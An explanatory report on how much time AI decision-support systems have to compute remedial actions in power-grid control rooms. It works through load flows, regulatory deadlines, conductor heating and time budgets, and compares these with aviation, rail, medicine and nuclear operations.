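# Response time limits on AI decision support in safety-critical operations

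## What does an AI assistant do in a control room, and why does its speed matter?

An electricity transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines and substations that carries power from large plants and wind farms to cities, factories and local networks. The company that runs the grid has a control room, where a few people watch the load on the lines around the clock and step in when a line gets too close to its limit. The operator is the person there who is responsible for the system and decides which action to take. A decision-support system, or assistant, is software that detects problems and recommends actions but leaves the decision to the operator.

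Many control rooms still have little AI support. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) described operators at RTE, the French grid company, as highly trained engineers who look for solutions mostly by hand, drawing on experience, and then test them in a simulator. In Germany, planners still often work out by hand which lines to switch, according to *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026). However, the Dutch transmission company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) credits the tool with showing that even simple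 switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%.

The assistant has to finish while the operator can still act on its answer. The more it calculates, the longer it takes, and a thorough analysis requires an enormous amount of calculation.

### A line fails

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, two lines, A and B, carry wind power from the north of a country to the south. A carries 900 megawatts (MW) and B carries 1,000 MW. B can carry 1,200 MW indefinitely and 1,400 MW for a short while, because a conductor takes time to heat up. Lightning strikes A, and protection equipment disconnects it. A's power shifts to the remaining lines, with about 40% going to B, which now carries 1,360 MW.

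Nothing else has broken yet, but B is 160 MW above its permanent limit. Unless someone reduces its load, B will drop out too and its load will shift to its neighbours, which is how a single fault grows into a blackout.

The operator needs a remedial action, meaning a step that removes or prevents a breach of operating limits. Regulation 2017/1485, the European Union's guideline on running transmission systems, lists ten categories of remedial action, from bringing a line back early from maintenance to disconnecting customers, and three of them are relevant here.

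A topology action changes the connections among lines and busbars, the heavy conductors inside a substation to which the lines attach. A switch called a coupler joins two busbars. Opening it splits the substation in two, so power that used to pass straight through flows by another route. Switching is quick and costs almost nothing, and German law gives network measures of this kind priority over paying power plants. But a topology action only moves the load, so whatever comes off B shifts to other parts of the network.

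Redispatch means paying power plants to change their output. If shifting 1 MW of generation from a northern plant to a southern one takes 0.5 MW off B, then 320 MW have to shift. This is expensive. Redispatch is a large part of German congestion management, which cost €2.9 billion in 2024 (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*). It can also be slow, since a plant that is not running sometimes needs a few hours to start.

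Disconnecting customers is the last of the three. It relieves the line, at the price of a small blackout to avoid a large one.

### Load flow, AC and DC

Operators cannot see any of these effects from the control desk in advance. Power divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, so a switch in one substation can change flows a hundred kilometres away. To predict the result, the operator or the assistant runs a load flow, which calculates how much power each line carries in a given state of the grid.

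The full version is the AC load flow. At each node of the grid, it calculates a voltage and an angle (roughly, how far the alternating current there runs ahead of or behind the current at a reference point). The equations linking them are nonlinear, so the program starts with a guess, measures the error, corrects the guess and repeats. Sometimes the guesses never settle. That may mean the voltage in the real grid would collapse, or only that the first guess was poor, and it isn't easy to tell which.

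The DC load flow, which despite its name has nothing to do with direct-current lines, is a linear approximation. It ignores losses and differences in voltage level, and treats the flow on a line as a constant times the difference between the angles at its two ends. Because everything is now linear, the effect of a failure shrinks to one multiplication:

new flow on B = old flow on B + factor × old flow on A = 1,000 + 0.4 × 900 = 1,360 MW

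The factor depends only on the layout of the grid, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver built on this principle. On a real grid model from Elia Group, a Belgian and German grid company, the solver ran about 48 million DC load flows a second on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with about 2,000 a second for a common open-source program on 96 processor cores.

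A DC load flow is less accurate than an AC one. The same paper reports errors of up to 10% against the AC result, and the DC method gives no voltages. For line B, a 10% error is 136 MW, so the true flow might be barely above the permanent limit or well past the temporary one. A DC load flow is good enough to sort promising actions from hopeless ones, but it is a poor basis for the final decision.

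### Before the fault and after it

Grid companies use the N-1 check to test in advance whether the grid would stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as line A. The program takes a grid of N elements, removes one, runs a load flow, looks for overloads, puts the element back and removes the next. European law requires grid companies to simulate a list of such failures at least once every 15 minutes. The lists for the two European grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied in 2026 contained 752 and 365 outages.

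Suppose the check had flagged B an hour before the lightning. The operator could have taken a preventive action, which is in place before the fault, or relied on a corrective action, which is taken only after the fault (European rules call it "curative"). Which of B's two limits applies depends on whether the grid company has a corrective action it trusts. If it has none, it must bring the predicted 1,360 MW down to the permanent limit of 1,200 MW in advance, so it pays for 320 MW of redispatch in every windy hour to guard against a fault that will probably not occur. If it has one, the flow only needs to stay below the temporary limit of 1,400 MW, so the company can do nothing in advance and save the money. According to *Multi-step Optimisation*, part of the documentation for the open-source grid toolkit PowSyBl, only companies with corrective actions of their own let a line's temporary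 limit exceed its permanent one.

The corrective approach is cheaper, but the saving depends on somebody acting in time. Under the *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, the company still prepares curative actions before the fault. An assistant has to search for a new action when the prepared one no longer fits, for instance because the wind forecast was wrong or the fault was not on the list.

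Even when B is easy to relieve, there is another reason to search after a fault. Once A is out, the damaged grid becomes the new starting point, and it too should survive the loss of any one element. European law exempts grid companies from this standard while they prepare and carry out remedial actions, but the longer the calculation takes, the longer the grid is exposed to a second failure that could do far more harm than the first.

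### Why the choice is a search

Before recommending an action to relieve line B, an assistant must therefore simulate the action, check that it relieves B, and repeat the whole line-by-line N-1 check on the resulting grid. The 2017 paper *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* put the computation for this N-1 check at 10,000 times that of a simplified one.

A small example gives the scale. Say there are 1,000 candidate actions and 500 possible failures, and one AC load flow takes 10 milliseconds. Then the assistant needs

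1,000 × 500 × 0.01 seconds = 5,000 seconds,

or about 83 minutes on one processor core. The 10 milliseconds are a middling figure. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) measured between 1.1 and 6.8 milliseconds per outage for a specialised solver, on grids of roughly 1,400 to 9,200 nodes, and the widely used program pandapower was 14 to 18 times slower.

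More computing power can shorten the 83 minutes, up to a point. The candidates don't depend on each other, so 80 cores could in principle finish in about a minute. A GPU does not improve much on that for AC calculations, since *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (2026) found one GPU comparable to 80 well-optimised cores.

The main difficulty is that often no single action is enough, so the assistant has to find a combination. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) studied a part of the Dutch grid where expected solar parks would overload the lines. Removing all the overloads required reconfiguring two or three substations together. On one of the grids in the 2026 study by Westerbeck and colleagues, the simplest remedy needed two substation splits, or one split and two disconnected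 lines, and each step alone made the problem worse. An assistant that tries actions one at a time and keeps the best would miss such a remedy.

With pairs and triples of the same 1,000 actions, the sum grows like this:

| Actions combined | Candidates | Load flows | AC, one core | AC, 80 cores | DC, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 500,000 | 83 minutes | 1 minute | 0.01 seconds |
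| Two | 499,500 | 250 million | 29 days | 9 hours | 5 seconds |
| Three | 166 million | 83 billion | 26 years | 4 months | 29 minutes |

The AC columns assume 10 milliseconds per load flow and a perfect division of the work, while the DC column uses the rate of 48 million a second from the Elia grid. Better hardware reduces each figure by a fixed factor, but adding one more action to the combination increases it several hundred times.

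Operators can have far more than 1,000 actions to choose from. The Dutch case had only seven controllable substations, yet these allowed about 200 single reconfigurations, 15,000 double and 600,000 triple. Viebahn and colleagues estimated that a complete search would take days to weeks at one second per load flow. The larger grid in the 2026 study offered 168,596 substation reconfigurations and 318 lines to disconnect. Combining up to three reconfigurations with up to two disconnections gives about 10¹⁹ possibilities. For the whole French high-voltage grid, with some 6,200 substations and more than a dozen configurations each, Donnot (2019), in *LEAP nets for power grid perturbations*, estimated at least 10⁶²⁰⁰ possibilities, too many for any computer to search even without a deadline. Grid companies have restricted operators to a very small set of candidate operations, which makes the choice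 manageable but leaves most of the grid's flexibility unused.

An operator might want to calculate more than a load flow. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) ran 57,122 single and double failures through an optimisation of power flows and a test for small-signal instability, in which small disturbances grow instead of dying away. This took a computing cluster about five hours, without comparing any remedial actions.

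### From alarm to switch

Back to line B, which is still at 1,360 MW. Between the lightning and the remedy lies a chain of six steps.

The first step is detection. Measurements reach the control room, and software works out the state of the grid and finds the overload. The assistant then searches for a solution by putting together candidate actions and simulating them. In practice it alternates between the two, since the results for one batch of candidates guide the choice of the next. Suppose opening a coupler in the north brings B down to 1,130 MW, but the loss of a third line would then overload a transformer, so the assistant rejects it. Opening a different coupler and moving 60 MW between power plants brings B to 1,180 MW and passes all 500 tests. So does redispatching 320 MW without any switching, but it costs much more.

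The assistant then has to narrow its results to a few for display, because *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, a 2026 paper, calls it impractical for an operator to evaluate thousands of configurations in real time. A demonstration in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) shows the usual form, which is a ranked list of switching options. The operator can test each option in a load flow simulation before choosing. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options, so that the operator does more than accept or reject one.

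In the fifth step, the operator chooses between the two remaining options and may know things that the grid model leaves out, such as a crew working in one of the substations. The operator remains responsible for the decision. Marot and colleagues warn that people who rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose the expertise they need when the software fails. The last step is execution. In this example, the operator takes the cheaper option, opens the coupler by remote control and instructs the plants, and B falls back under 1,200 MW.

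Railway dispatchers who reroute trains around a blocked track and air traffic controllers who keep aircraft apart work through much the same chain. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared the three fields and found that people in all of them choose preventive and corrective measures from a large set, often in real time. In *Position paper on AI*, Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) model all three with the same mathematics, as a sequence of states, actions and rewards.

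All six steps must fit within the time window, which runs from the start of the problem to the last moment at which an action still helps. When the window is short, some steps must be cut back, and each cut carries its own risk. An assistant that tries fewer candidates may miss the one pair of switches that works. If it simulates fewer failures, or relies on DC load flows alone, it may recommend an action that leaves the grid exposed to the next fault or to a voltage problem it did not calculate. An operator with less time may simply accept the first option on the list. Execution is the hardest step to shorten because the assistant cannot speed up breakers or power plants, though it can favour actions that work quickly. The length of the window mainly determines which steps must be cut back and by how much.

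## How long do operators have to act?

After the lightning, Line B is carrying 1,360 MW, and its operator has a few minutes to act. If a forecast had shown the same overload the day before, the operator would have had hours, enough to start a power plant and prevent it. Time windows in grid operation range from twelve months to a few seconds, with the longest set by markets and regulators and the shortest by physics.

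### From a year ahead to the same day

Grid companies study the same hour of operation many times before it arrives. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes the North American sequence: seasonal studies up to 12 months ahead, maintenance outage studies up to 45 days ahead, week-ahead and next-day studies, and then look-ahead studies in the last 24 hours.

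Early studies allow plenty of time for calculation, but their inputs are unreliable because nobody yet knows the weather or which plant will have broken down. Later studies have better forecasts but less time. An assistant working 45 days ahead has ample time to search, but the grid state it is analysing will probably never occur.

In Europe, planning is busiest the day before. The main auction for the next day's electricity closes at noon, and grid companies don't know which plants will run until the results are out, so most of the work falls in the afternoon and evening. ACER's security analysis methodology requires a coordinated analysis covering every time interval of the next day. Intraday analyses then update that analysis as forecasts change.

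Under the same methodology, companies should take a preventive action that affects their neighbours as late as its lead time allows, provided the newest analysis still shows a need for it. They wait because the problem may disappear if the wind drops. They may act earlier if they want more room for manoeuvre.

Each remedy for an overload has its own deadline. Suppose the forecast shows line B overloaded at 18:00. A cold power plant that needs four hours to start must get its order by 14:00. A running plant that can change its output in 15 minutes can wait until 17:45, and a remote-controlled coupler until a minute or so before 18:00. If the assistant recommends the cold plant at 14:10, the advice is too late to prevent the overload, which is still nearly four hours away.

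Getting a neighbouring grid company's acceptance can also take up some of the time operators have to act. Under ACER's methodology, an action is by default relevant across borders if it shifts the flow on a neighbour's critical line by more than 5% of that line's permanent limit. When the grid is within its limits but could not withstand the next failure, the grid company must get the neighbour's acceptance before taking such an action. In an emergency, it must do so only if conditions allow.

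### Two rules of thirty minutes

NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America's grids, sets two separate 30-minute limits that apply once planning is over.

One time limit governs how often a company must check the state of its grid. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a binding standard, requires a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers the grid's present state and the states that would follow the next failure, much like the N-1 check that European companies must run every 15 minutes. Most companies assess every five minutes, according to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024). The shorter cycle leaves time to repair the grid model if the software fails to find a solution.

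The other limit governs how long a dangerous state may last. NERC uses the term Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits for grid limits whose breach could lead to instability, a chain of failures or the grid breaking apart. Each has its own maximum time for a breach, Tv, after which the risk to the wider grid becomes "greater than acceptable". Tv may not exceed 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual figure. *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), from the US federal energy regulator FERC, adds that a breach is acceptable only in the limited time after a failure, while operators are working to end the breach. For a breach of an ordinary limit, the standard requires the company to start its prepared plan but gives no number of minutes.

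The half hour between assessments is a convention rather than a limit set by the physics of a grid. It already appeared in a technical reference by NERC (2003). One respondent, in comments NERC (2014) collected on a later draft, asked for two hours instead, arguing that companies already had that long to regain their overview after evacuating a control room.

Reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee whole regions of the grid, differ on when the clock for a breach starts. For NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024), a review team interviewed 16 of the 17 coordinators and asked what they do when a storm or a string of failures creates a danger that no one has studied before. One gives its staff 15 minutes to find out whether the next failure would spread, and counts those minutes towards the 30-minute limit. If the study isn't finished by then, the coordinator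 declares an emergency and acts as though the failure would spread. Another starts the clock only when a study has confirmed the danger.

If the study takes 15 minutes, the first coordinator has 15 minutes left to find and carry out a remedy, and the second has 30. Software that cut the study to two minutes would give the first coordinator 13 more minutes. The second would still have 30, but its grid would be in danger for 13 fewer minutes.

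The coordinators don't agree on which limits deserve this treatment. Together they had set 99 such limits, but five coordinators had set none and one had set 44. The time limit an assistant has to meet can therefore depend on which region the overload occurs in.

### How a hot conductor becomes a countdown

An overloaded power line heats up, expands and sags towards the ground. If it gets too close to a tree, it short-circuits and goes out of service. Anderson and colleagues write that three such short circuits set off the blackout of August 2003.

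A simple heat balance gives the time available. Current heats the conductor in proportion to the square of the current, while the air cools it roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is than its surroundings. After a jump in current the temperature climbs quickly, then levels off at a new final value. It reaches the permitted maximum after

t = τ × ln[(T_final − T_start) / (T_final − T_max)]

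Here ln is the natural logarithm, and τ is the time the conductor takes to complete about 63% of its temperature change. For a large overhead conductor, 10 minutes is a reasonable value for τ.

Suppose line B reaches its permitted 80 °C at exactly its permanent limit of 1,200 MW, on a day when an unloaded conductor would sit at 30 °C. At 1,000 MW, before the lightning, it is at about 65 °C. At 1,360 MW it would end up at 94 °C. So the operator has

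10 × ln(29.5 / 14.2) = 7.3 minutes

before B gets too hot. If the air is 10 degrees warmer, the same sum gives two minutes.

Grid companies apply this curve through short-term ratings, each of which allows a higher load for a fixed time. The coordinators in the NERC review mentioned ratings for 15 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. On the assumptions above, B could carry about 1,250 MW for 15 minutes and 1,210 MW for 30. B's earlier temporary limit of 1,400 MW would be a six-minute rating.

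The operator can gain time by partly reducing the overload. If a quick first step brings B from 1,360 down to 1,250 MW after four minutes, the conductor will take another eight minutes to reach 80 °C instead of three. B is still overloaded, but the assistant has five more minutes to look for the rest of the solution.

A company can also give its operators more time by limiting the flow before a fault. If the company had held B to 900 MW beforehand, the flow after the fault would have been 1,260 MW and the window nearly 17 minutes. Some of the coordinators similarly keep the flow a margin below their most important limits, because operating at the limit may leave too little time to correct a breach. Limiting the flow in this way leaves transmission capacity unused.

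An operator cannot be sure that a line will stay in service past its rated time. At 81 °C the line sags slightly more than it should, and whether that causes a problem depends on how close the trees are. At some higher load, a protective relay may automatically disconnect the line. When the coordinators study cascading failures, they have to assume a load at which a line disconnects, and their assumptions range from 100% of a 15-minute rating to 125% of a two-hour rating or 140% of an emergency rating.

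A transformer's insulation ages faster the hotter it gets. Anderson and colleagues report that operators will even disconnect customers to keep a transformer from exceeding 90 to 100% of its thermal rating. Another ten minutes of overload may shorten the transformer's life even if nothing breaks that day.

### Events that are over in seconds

A grid's generators all turn in step. Suddenly losing a large plant or an important line can push some of them out of step within a second or two, or start power swings that grow until the grid splits. No operator can respond in time. Cassiadoro and colleagues cite a European case in which a busbar coupler opened, lines overloaded one after another, and the grid split in two within 20 seconds.

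Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual N-1 check cannot detect the problem. It compares the grid before a failure with the grid after it has settled, and assumes that it does settle. Some programs simulate the seconds in between, but the coordinators in the NERC review said that today's tools need too much manual data entry and are too slow for real-time use, and most of the coordinators wanted faster ones.

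To keep the grid stable, operators therefore have to act before a failure happens. Studies find the highest flow at which the grid would survive a given failure, and operators keep the flow below that limit. If the flow exceeds it, they have the 30 minutes of Tv to bring it back down. If the failure happens during that time, only automatic equipment can respond fast enough. North American companies install remedial action schemes, which disconnect chosen generators or customers as soon as a particular failure occurs. One coordinator relies on these schemes so heavily that it has set no interconnection limits.

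### Aircraft, trains and patients

In air traffic, the time left to act is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they approach each other. If two jets each fly at 480 knots directly toward each other, the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles every minute. Medium-term conflict detection, a planning aid for controllers, typically predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, when these two jets are still 320 nautical miles apart. Short-term conflict alert, an alarm on the controller's screen, predicts them about two minutes ahead, when the jets are 32 nautical miles apart.

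The last layer of collision protection, TCAS II, bypasses the controller. This system aboard airliners orders the pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with the longest warnings at high altitude. At 35 seconds, the two jets approaching head-on are nine miles apart. If one were instead overtaking the other at a speed 30 knots faster, it would take 20 minutes to close ten miles, and the controller could watch the conflict develop.

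Looking further ahead would give controllers more time but also produce more false alarms, because wind and changes of course make predictions of position less reliable over longer periods. Medicine has the same trade-off. Hatib and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis*, trained an algorithm to warn of dangerously low blood pressure from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. It recognised 88% of cases fifteen minutes before an episode, with false alarms in 13% of the comparison periods, and 92% five minutes before, with false alarms in 8%. Blood pressure was clearly normal in the comparison periods, which makes the task easier than at a bedside, where many patients have pressure between normal and dangerously low.

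How long a railway dispatcher has to act depends on the gaps between trains. Mussi and colleagues describe how one disruption in dense traffic can set off a cascade of further changes, on a German network that carries more than 40,000 train journeys a day. If trains run every five minutes and must stay at least three minutes apart, each gap has two minutes to spare, so a train that stops for longer than two minutes delays the next one. If it stops for ten minutes, the next train is eight minutes late, the one after that six, then four, then two. Including the first train's delay, that adds up to 30 minutes. A 20-minute stop causes 110 minutes of delay, almost four times as much.

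The table gives the longest windows first.

| Setting | Window | What sets it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal grid study | Up to 12 months | Planning calendar | Cassiadoro and colleagues |
| Study of maintenance outages | Up to 45 days | Outage schedule | Cassiadoro and colleagues |
| European day-ahead analysis | Afternoon and evening before | Power market timetable | ACER, auction times |
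| Overloaded line, by rating | 2 hours, 30 or 15 minutes | Heating of the conductor | NERC |
| North American grid assessment | Every 30 minutes, often every 5 | Regulation | NERC, Anderson and colleagues |
| Breach of an interconnection limit | At most 30 minutes, usually 15 | Regulation, based on risk | FERC, Anderson and colleagues |
| Medium-term conflict detection | About 20 minutes | Flight paths, reliability of forecasts | Typical setting |
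| Warning of low blood pressure | 5 to 15 minutes | The patient's circulation | Hatib and colleagues |
| Line B after the lightning | 7 minutes | Heating of the conductor | Worked example |
| Train stopped on a busy line | 2 minutes to the first knock-on delay | Gaps between trains | Worked example |
| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes | Flight paths | Typical setting |
| Onboard collision avoidance | 15 to 35 seconds | Flight paths | TCAS II thresholds |
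| Cascade after a busbar split | 20 seconds | Overloads and relays | Cassiadoro and colleagues |

### Hard and soft deadlines

Operators with the same amount of time to act can face very different demands, depending on what happens when that time runs out. Engineers call a deadline hard if a late answer is worthless, and soft if a late answer is only less valuable.

Collision avoidance has a hard deadline, because advice is useless once the aircraft have passed or collided. Deadlines for handling train delays are mostly soft, because a new timetable that comes five minutes late still helps, though less. But a problem with a soft deadline can include decisions with hard ones. Once a delayed train passes the last junction before a blocked track, it can no longer be rerouted. The cold power plant that had to start by 14:00 is a similar case.

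An overloaded power line is harder to classify because the danger grows gradually as the conductor sags, but the line goes out of service suddenly, at a point nobody knows exactly.

Regulators set Tv as a hard legal limit on a risk that builds up gradually. One coordinator in the NERC review asked whether operators should cut off customers in midwinter to meet a 30-minute limit if steps they have already taken will end the breach after 40 minutes.

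Whether it is better to disconnect customers to meet the limit or to wait depends on how likely a failure is during the wait. In an invented but plausible example, meeting the limit means disconnecting 500 MW for ten minutes, a certain loss of 83 megawatt-hours. Waiting exposes the region for ten minutes to a failure that would black out 10,000 MW for ten hours, a loss of 100,000 megawatt-hours. If that failure happens once a year on average, its chance in any ten minutes is about 1 in 53,000, so the expected loss from waiting is about 2 megawatt-hours and waiting looks far better. In a storm that makes the failure 100 times as likely, the expected loss rises to about 190 megawatt-hours, and disconnecting customers is the better choice.

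The coordinators disagree about whether to disconnect customers before a further failure occurs. One considers it poor practice to disconnect 50 MW to prevent a possible local loss of 100 MW, while others will disconnect customers if they run out of time. The case for the fixed limit is that an operator at minute 29 can hardly estimate the odds of a failure to within a factor of 100, and that a remedy due at minute 40 may take until minute 50.

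The kind of deadline determines which of the assistant's delays matter. If the assistant usually answers in one minute but takes 20 in one case out of a hundred, its average is still under a minute and a quarter, which a railway dispatcher might find acceptable. On line B, with seven minutes until the conductor overheats, the 20-minute case is the main concern, especially if the difficult faults also take the longest to solve.

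## How much of that time is left for the computer?

An assistant that has 20 minutes until a line overheats can't spend 20 minutes calculating, because people and equipment need most of that time. The computing share is what remains:

computing share = time window − detection − data gathering − review − coordination − execution − safety margin

The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Minutes | Clock at the end |
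|---|---|---|
| Detecting the overload | 1 | 1 |
| Gathering data on the state of the grid | 1 | 2 |
| **Computing** | **4** | **6** |
| Operator's review | 5 | 11 |
| Coordination by telephone | 3 | 14 |
| Switching | 4 | 18 |
| Safety margin | 2 | 20 |

The computer has four minutes, a fifth of the window. If each AC load flow takes 10 milliseconds, 80 processor cores could test about 3,800 candidates against 500 possible failures in that time. That covers all 1,000 single actions from the earlier example but fewer than 1% of the pairs.

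Coordination takes time because much of it happens by voice. In the US control rooms that Anderson and colleagues describe, operators talk through most control actions with field crews and other control centres. They also submit any remedy they find to the reliability coordinator for approval. Some switches have no remote control, so a crew has to drive out and turn a crank. In those cases, four minutes for switching would not be nearly enough.

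The computer gets only the time that the other steps leave, so small changes elsewhere affect it a great deal. If the telephone calls take six minutes instead of three, the time for computing drops from four minutes to one. Extending the window from 20 minutes to 30 raises it from four minutes to 14. In North America, the usual time allowed for ending a breach of an interconnection limit is 15 minutes, one minute less than the other steps alone would take.

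Line B's conductor gets too hot after 7.3 minutes, so its schedule must be much tighter. Suppose detection and data take a minute each, the operator reviews the advice in two minutes without calling anyone, opening a remote-controlled coupler takes up to a minute, and one minute is kept in reserve. That adds up to six minutes and leaves the computer about 80 seconds.

The sum is a little pessimistic because it treats the steps as consecutive. For example, an operator can warn a neighbouring company while the assistant is still searching, but won't yet know which action to propose.

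### The same sum in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have done this sum for decades, because the safety case for a reactor may depend on somebody closing a valve in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, set out the method in its 2012 guidance on human reliability during fires. The window runs from the start of the event until the action no longer helps, typically because something has suffered irreversible damage. Subtracting the delay before operators acknowledge an alarm or other cue gives the time available. The time required is the time to detect, diagnose and decide, plus the time to carry out the action, including the walk to the equipment. The margin is then

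margin = (time available − time required) / time required

In the 20-minute example, if the cue comes at once, the steps other than computing take 14 minutes. The margin without the computer is (20 − 14) / 14, or 43%. Four minutes of computing raise the time required to 18 minutes and cut the margin to 11%.

That comparison is somewhat biased against the assistant, since it assumes that an operator needs as long to review a recommendation as to find a remedy unaided. If the assistant cut those five minutes to one, the margin would return to 43%. An assistant that uses more time than it saves is worth having only if it finds better actions than the operator would have found alone.

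The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for staff who review reactor designs, sets no percentage. One method it accepts is a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. If a grid operator opened the wrong coupler and needed five minutes to notice and correct the mistake, the margin would have to be five minutes, leaving the computer one minute instead of four. The guide also calls for closer review of actions with limited margin, such as less than 30 minutes, which would include every version of the 20-minute example. If people cannot complete an action successfully, the designer should consider automating it.

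An action that is possible in the time may still be unreliable. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007) calls an action feasible if a crew can finish it in the time available, even if the crew succeeds in only one attempt out of three. The action counts as reliable only if different crews succeed repeatedly under varying conditions. An expert panel suggested that allowing twice the demonstrated time would cover the uncertainties, although the NRC did not make this a rule. Doubling the 14 minutes gives 28, so the grid example would fail this test even without a computer. The panel had in mind people working outside the control room during a fire, where smoke, locked doors and stiff handwheels can delay them. An operator at a desk faces fewer such delays, so a factor of two is probably too cautious for remote switching, but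 it may be about right when a crew has to drive out.

Some rules do not let a safety analysis count on operators during the first minutes of an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS 58.8* (1994), a standard for reactor design, sets minimum diagnosis times for different plant conditions. If a design needs action sooner than these times allow, automatic equipment has to take it. The times are deliberately conservative and do not predict how fast a real crew would be. The NRC warns that they come from tests with analogue controls and may not hold for newer ones. The same caution would apply to a control room with an AI assistant.

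The fire guidance is stricter in its initial screening of possible accidents, where it assumes that any newly added action needed within about an hour of the fire's start will fail. After an hour, the fire is probably out and extra staff can be on site. The NRC acknowledges that its screening values have no direct empirical basis, and a more detailed analysis can still credit the action with some chance of success.

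Engineers can also gain time by making the alarm sound earlier. A 1997 NRC notice describes a reactor where an alarm sounds when the water in a storage tank is low, leaving operators a certain amount of time to perform more than ten manual actions. Similarly, according to Anderson and colleagues, grid software flags a possible failure if it would bring the load on a line to 95% of its normal rating. Earlier alarms also mean more false alarms, as in air traffic.

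### The last moment to start

Slow remedies such as the cold power plant have to be started long before the overload. The assistant's advice must arrive earlier still, so that the operator can review and coordinate it first:

latest useful advice = deadline − lead time − review − coordination

Lead time here means the time from starting an action until it takes effect. If review takes five minutes and coordination takes three, advice to start the cold power plant by 14:00 must arrive by 13:52.

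In a small scenario devised by Marot and colleagues, an operator starts monitoring a grid with two areas at 7:00. Forecasts show a possible incident in area 2 at around 8:30. Only one preventive action is available, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. In area 1, an incident at around 9:00 could overload some lines, and the operator has three possible actions, each with a different set-up time.

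The scenario has no exact lead times, so those in this table are invented. For simplicity, every action has to take effect by the time of the incident.

| Action | Deadline | Lead time | Latest start | Latest useful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2, only option | 8:30 | 88 minutes | 7:02 | 6:54 |
| Area 1, slow option | 9:00 | 90 minutes | 7:30 | 7:22 |
| Area 1, medium option | 9:00 | 30 minutes | 8:30 | 8:22 |
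| Area 1, fast option | 9:00 | 5 minutes | 8:55 | 8:47 |

For area 2, the advice would have to arrive before the operator starts monitoring. At 7:00 the operator can still keep the option open, but only by skipping most of the review and the telephone calls. An assistant that starts at 7:00 and takes half an hour is also too late for the slow option in area 1. If it answers at 8:25, only the fast option is left. That is probably a switching action, which only moves the load.

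The operator should not always act as early as possible. In the scenario, the last simulation for area 1, at 8:00, shows that the problem has disappeared, so it was right to wait. The slow option has expired by then, but two others remain, so the operator has lost little by waiting. In area 2, waiting means losing the only option, and the forecast may still be wrong.

The two areas also affect each other. The preventive action in area 2 might leave area 1 less secure, and the simulation might not yet include a new maintenance outage. Studying both areas together would be more thorough, but the assistant would finish too late to help with the decision about area 2. It would do better to advise on area 2 first and show the latest starting time for each option. Marot and colleagues use the scenario to show that even an apparently simple case involves trade-offs between cost, safety and practicality,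 but they do not offer a solution.

### Advice that goes stale

The grid keeps changing while the assistant calculates and the operator reviews. A recommendation is stale if the grid has changed enough from the state used to calculate it that the advice is now wrong.

In the 20-minute example, the assistant takes its snapshot of the grid at minute 2. Switching starts at minute 14 and ends at minute 18, so the snapshot is 12 minutes old when the first switch moves and 16 when the last one does. Computing took only four of those minutes. If the assistant starts from the latest routine assessment instead of fresh data, the snapshot can be another five minutes older. Operators who test a plan by hand have the same problem. Anderson and colleagues describe operators saving a snapshot of the whole grid and loading it into a separate study program, where it does not update.

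Even gradual change can spoil a recommendation. The cheaper remedy for line B left it at 1,180 MW, 20 MW below its permanent limit. On the tight schedule above, the switching ends a little over four minutes after the snapshot. If rising wind adds 6 MW a minute to the line, B reaches about 1,206 MW by then, and the operator has to start again. The assistant could guard against this by accepting only actions that leave 50 MW to spare. With redispatch, that would mean shifting another 60 MW between power plants.

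A further fault does more harm to a recommendation than a gradual change does. In June 2022 a storm with winds of 80 to 90 miles an hour crossed Ohio and took out 42 transmission lines. A recommendation from a few minutes earlier might have relied on a line that was no longer in service. According to Anderson and colleagues, the operators reran their studies continuously and stayed on the telephone to compare line ratings and the grid's layout before taking any control action.

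Repeating the whole search just before switching would take too long, but checking the chosen action again is quick. Testing one action against 500 failures at 10 milliseconds each takes five seconds on a single core. But if the action fails this check at minute 14, only six minutes remain, and switching takes four. There is no time for a new search, so the assistant should have a second option ready and check that one too.

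### Slow answers and busy days

An AI assistant's response time varies, so planners have to decide which latency to put in the budget. The NRC faces the same question with people. In an example from its fire guidance, the quickest operators set a valve by hand in 15 to 20 minutes, while all 65 crews tested finished within 35. Under the guidance, analysts should use 35 minutes. The choice matters less when the window is long. If the window is six hours and the cue comes after 90 minutes, a crew that needs 35 minutes has a margin of 670%. Adding ten minutes of computing would still leave a margin of 500%.

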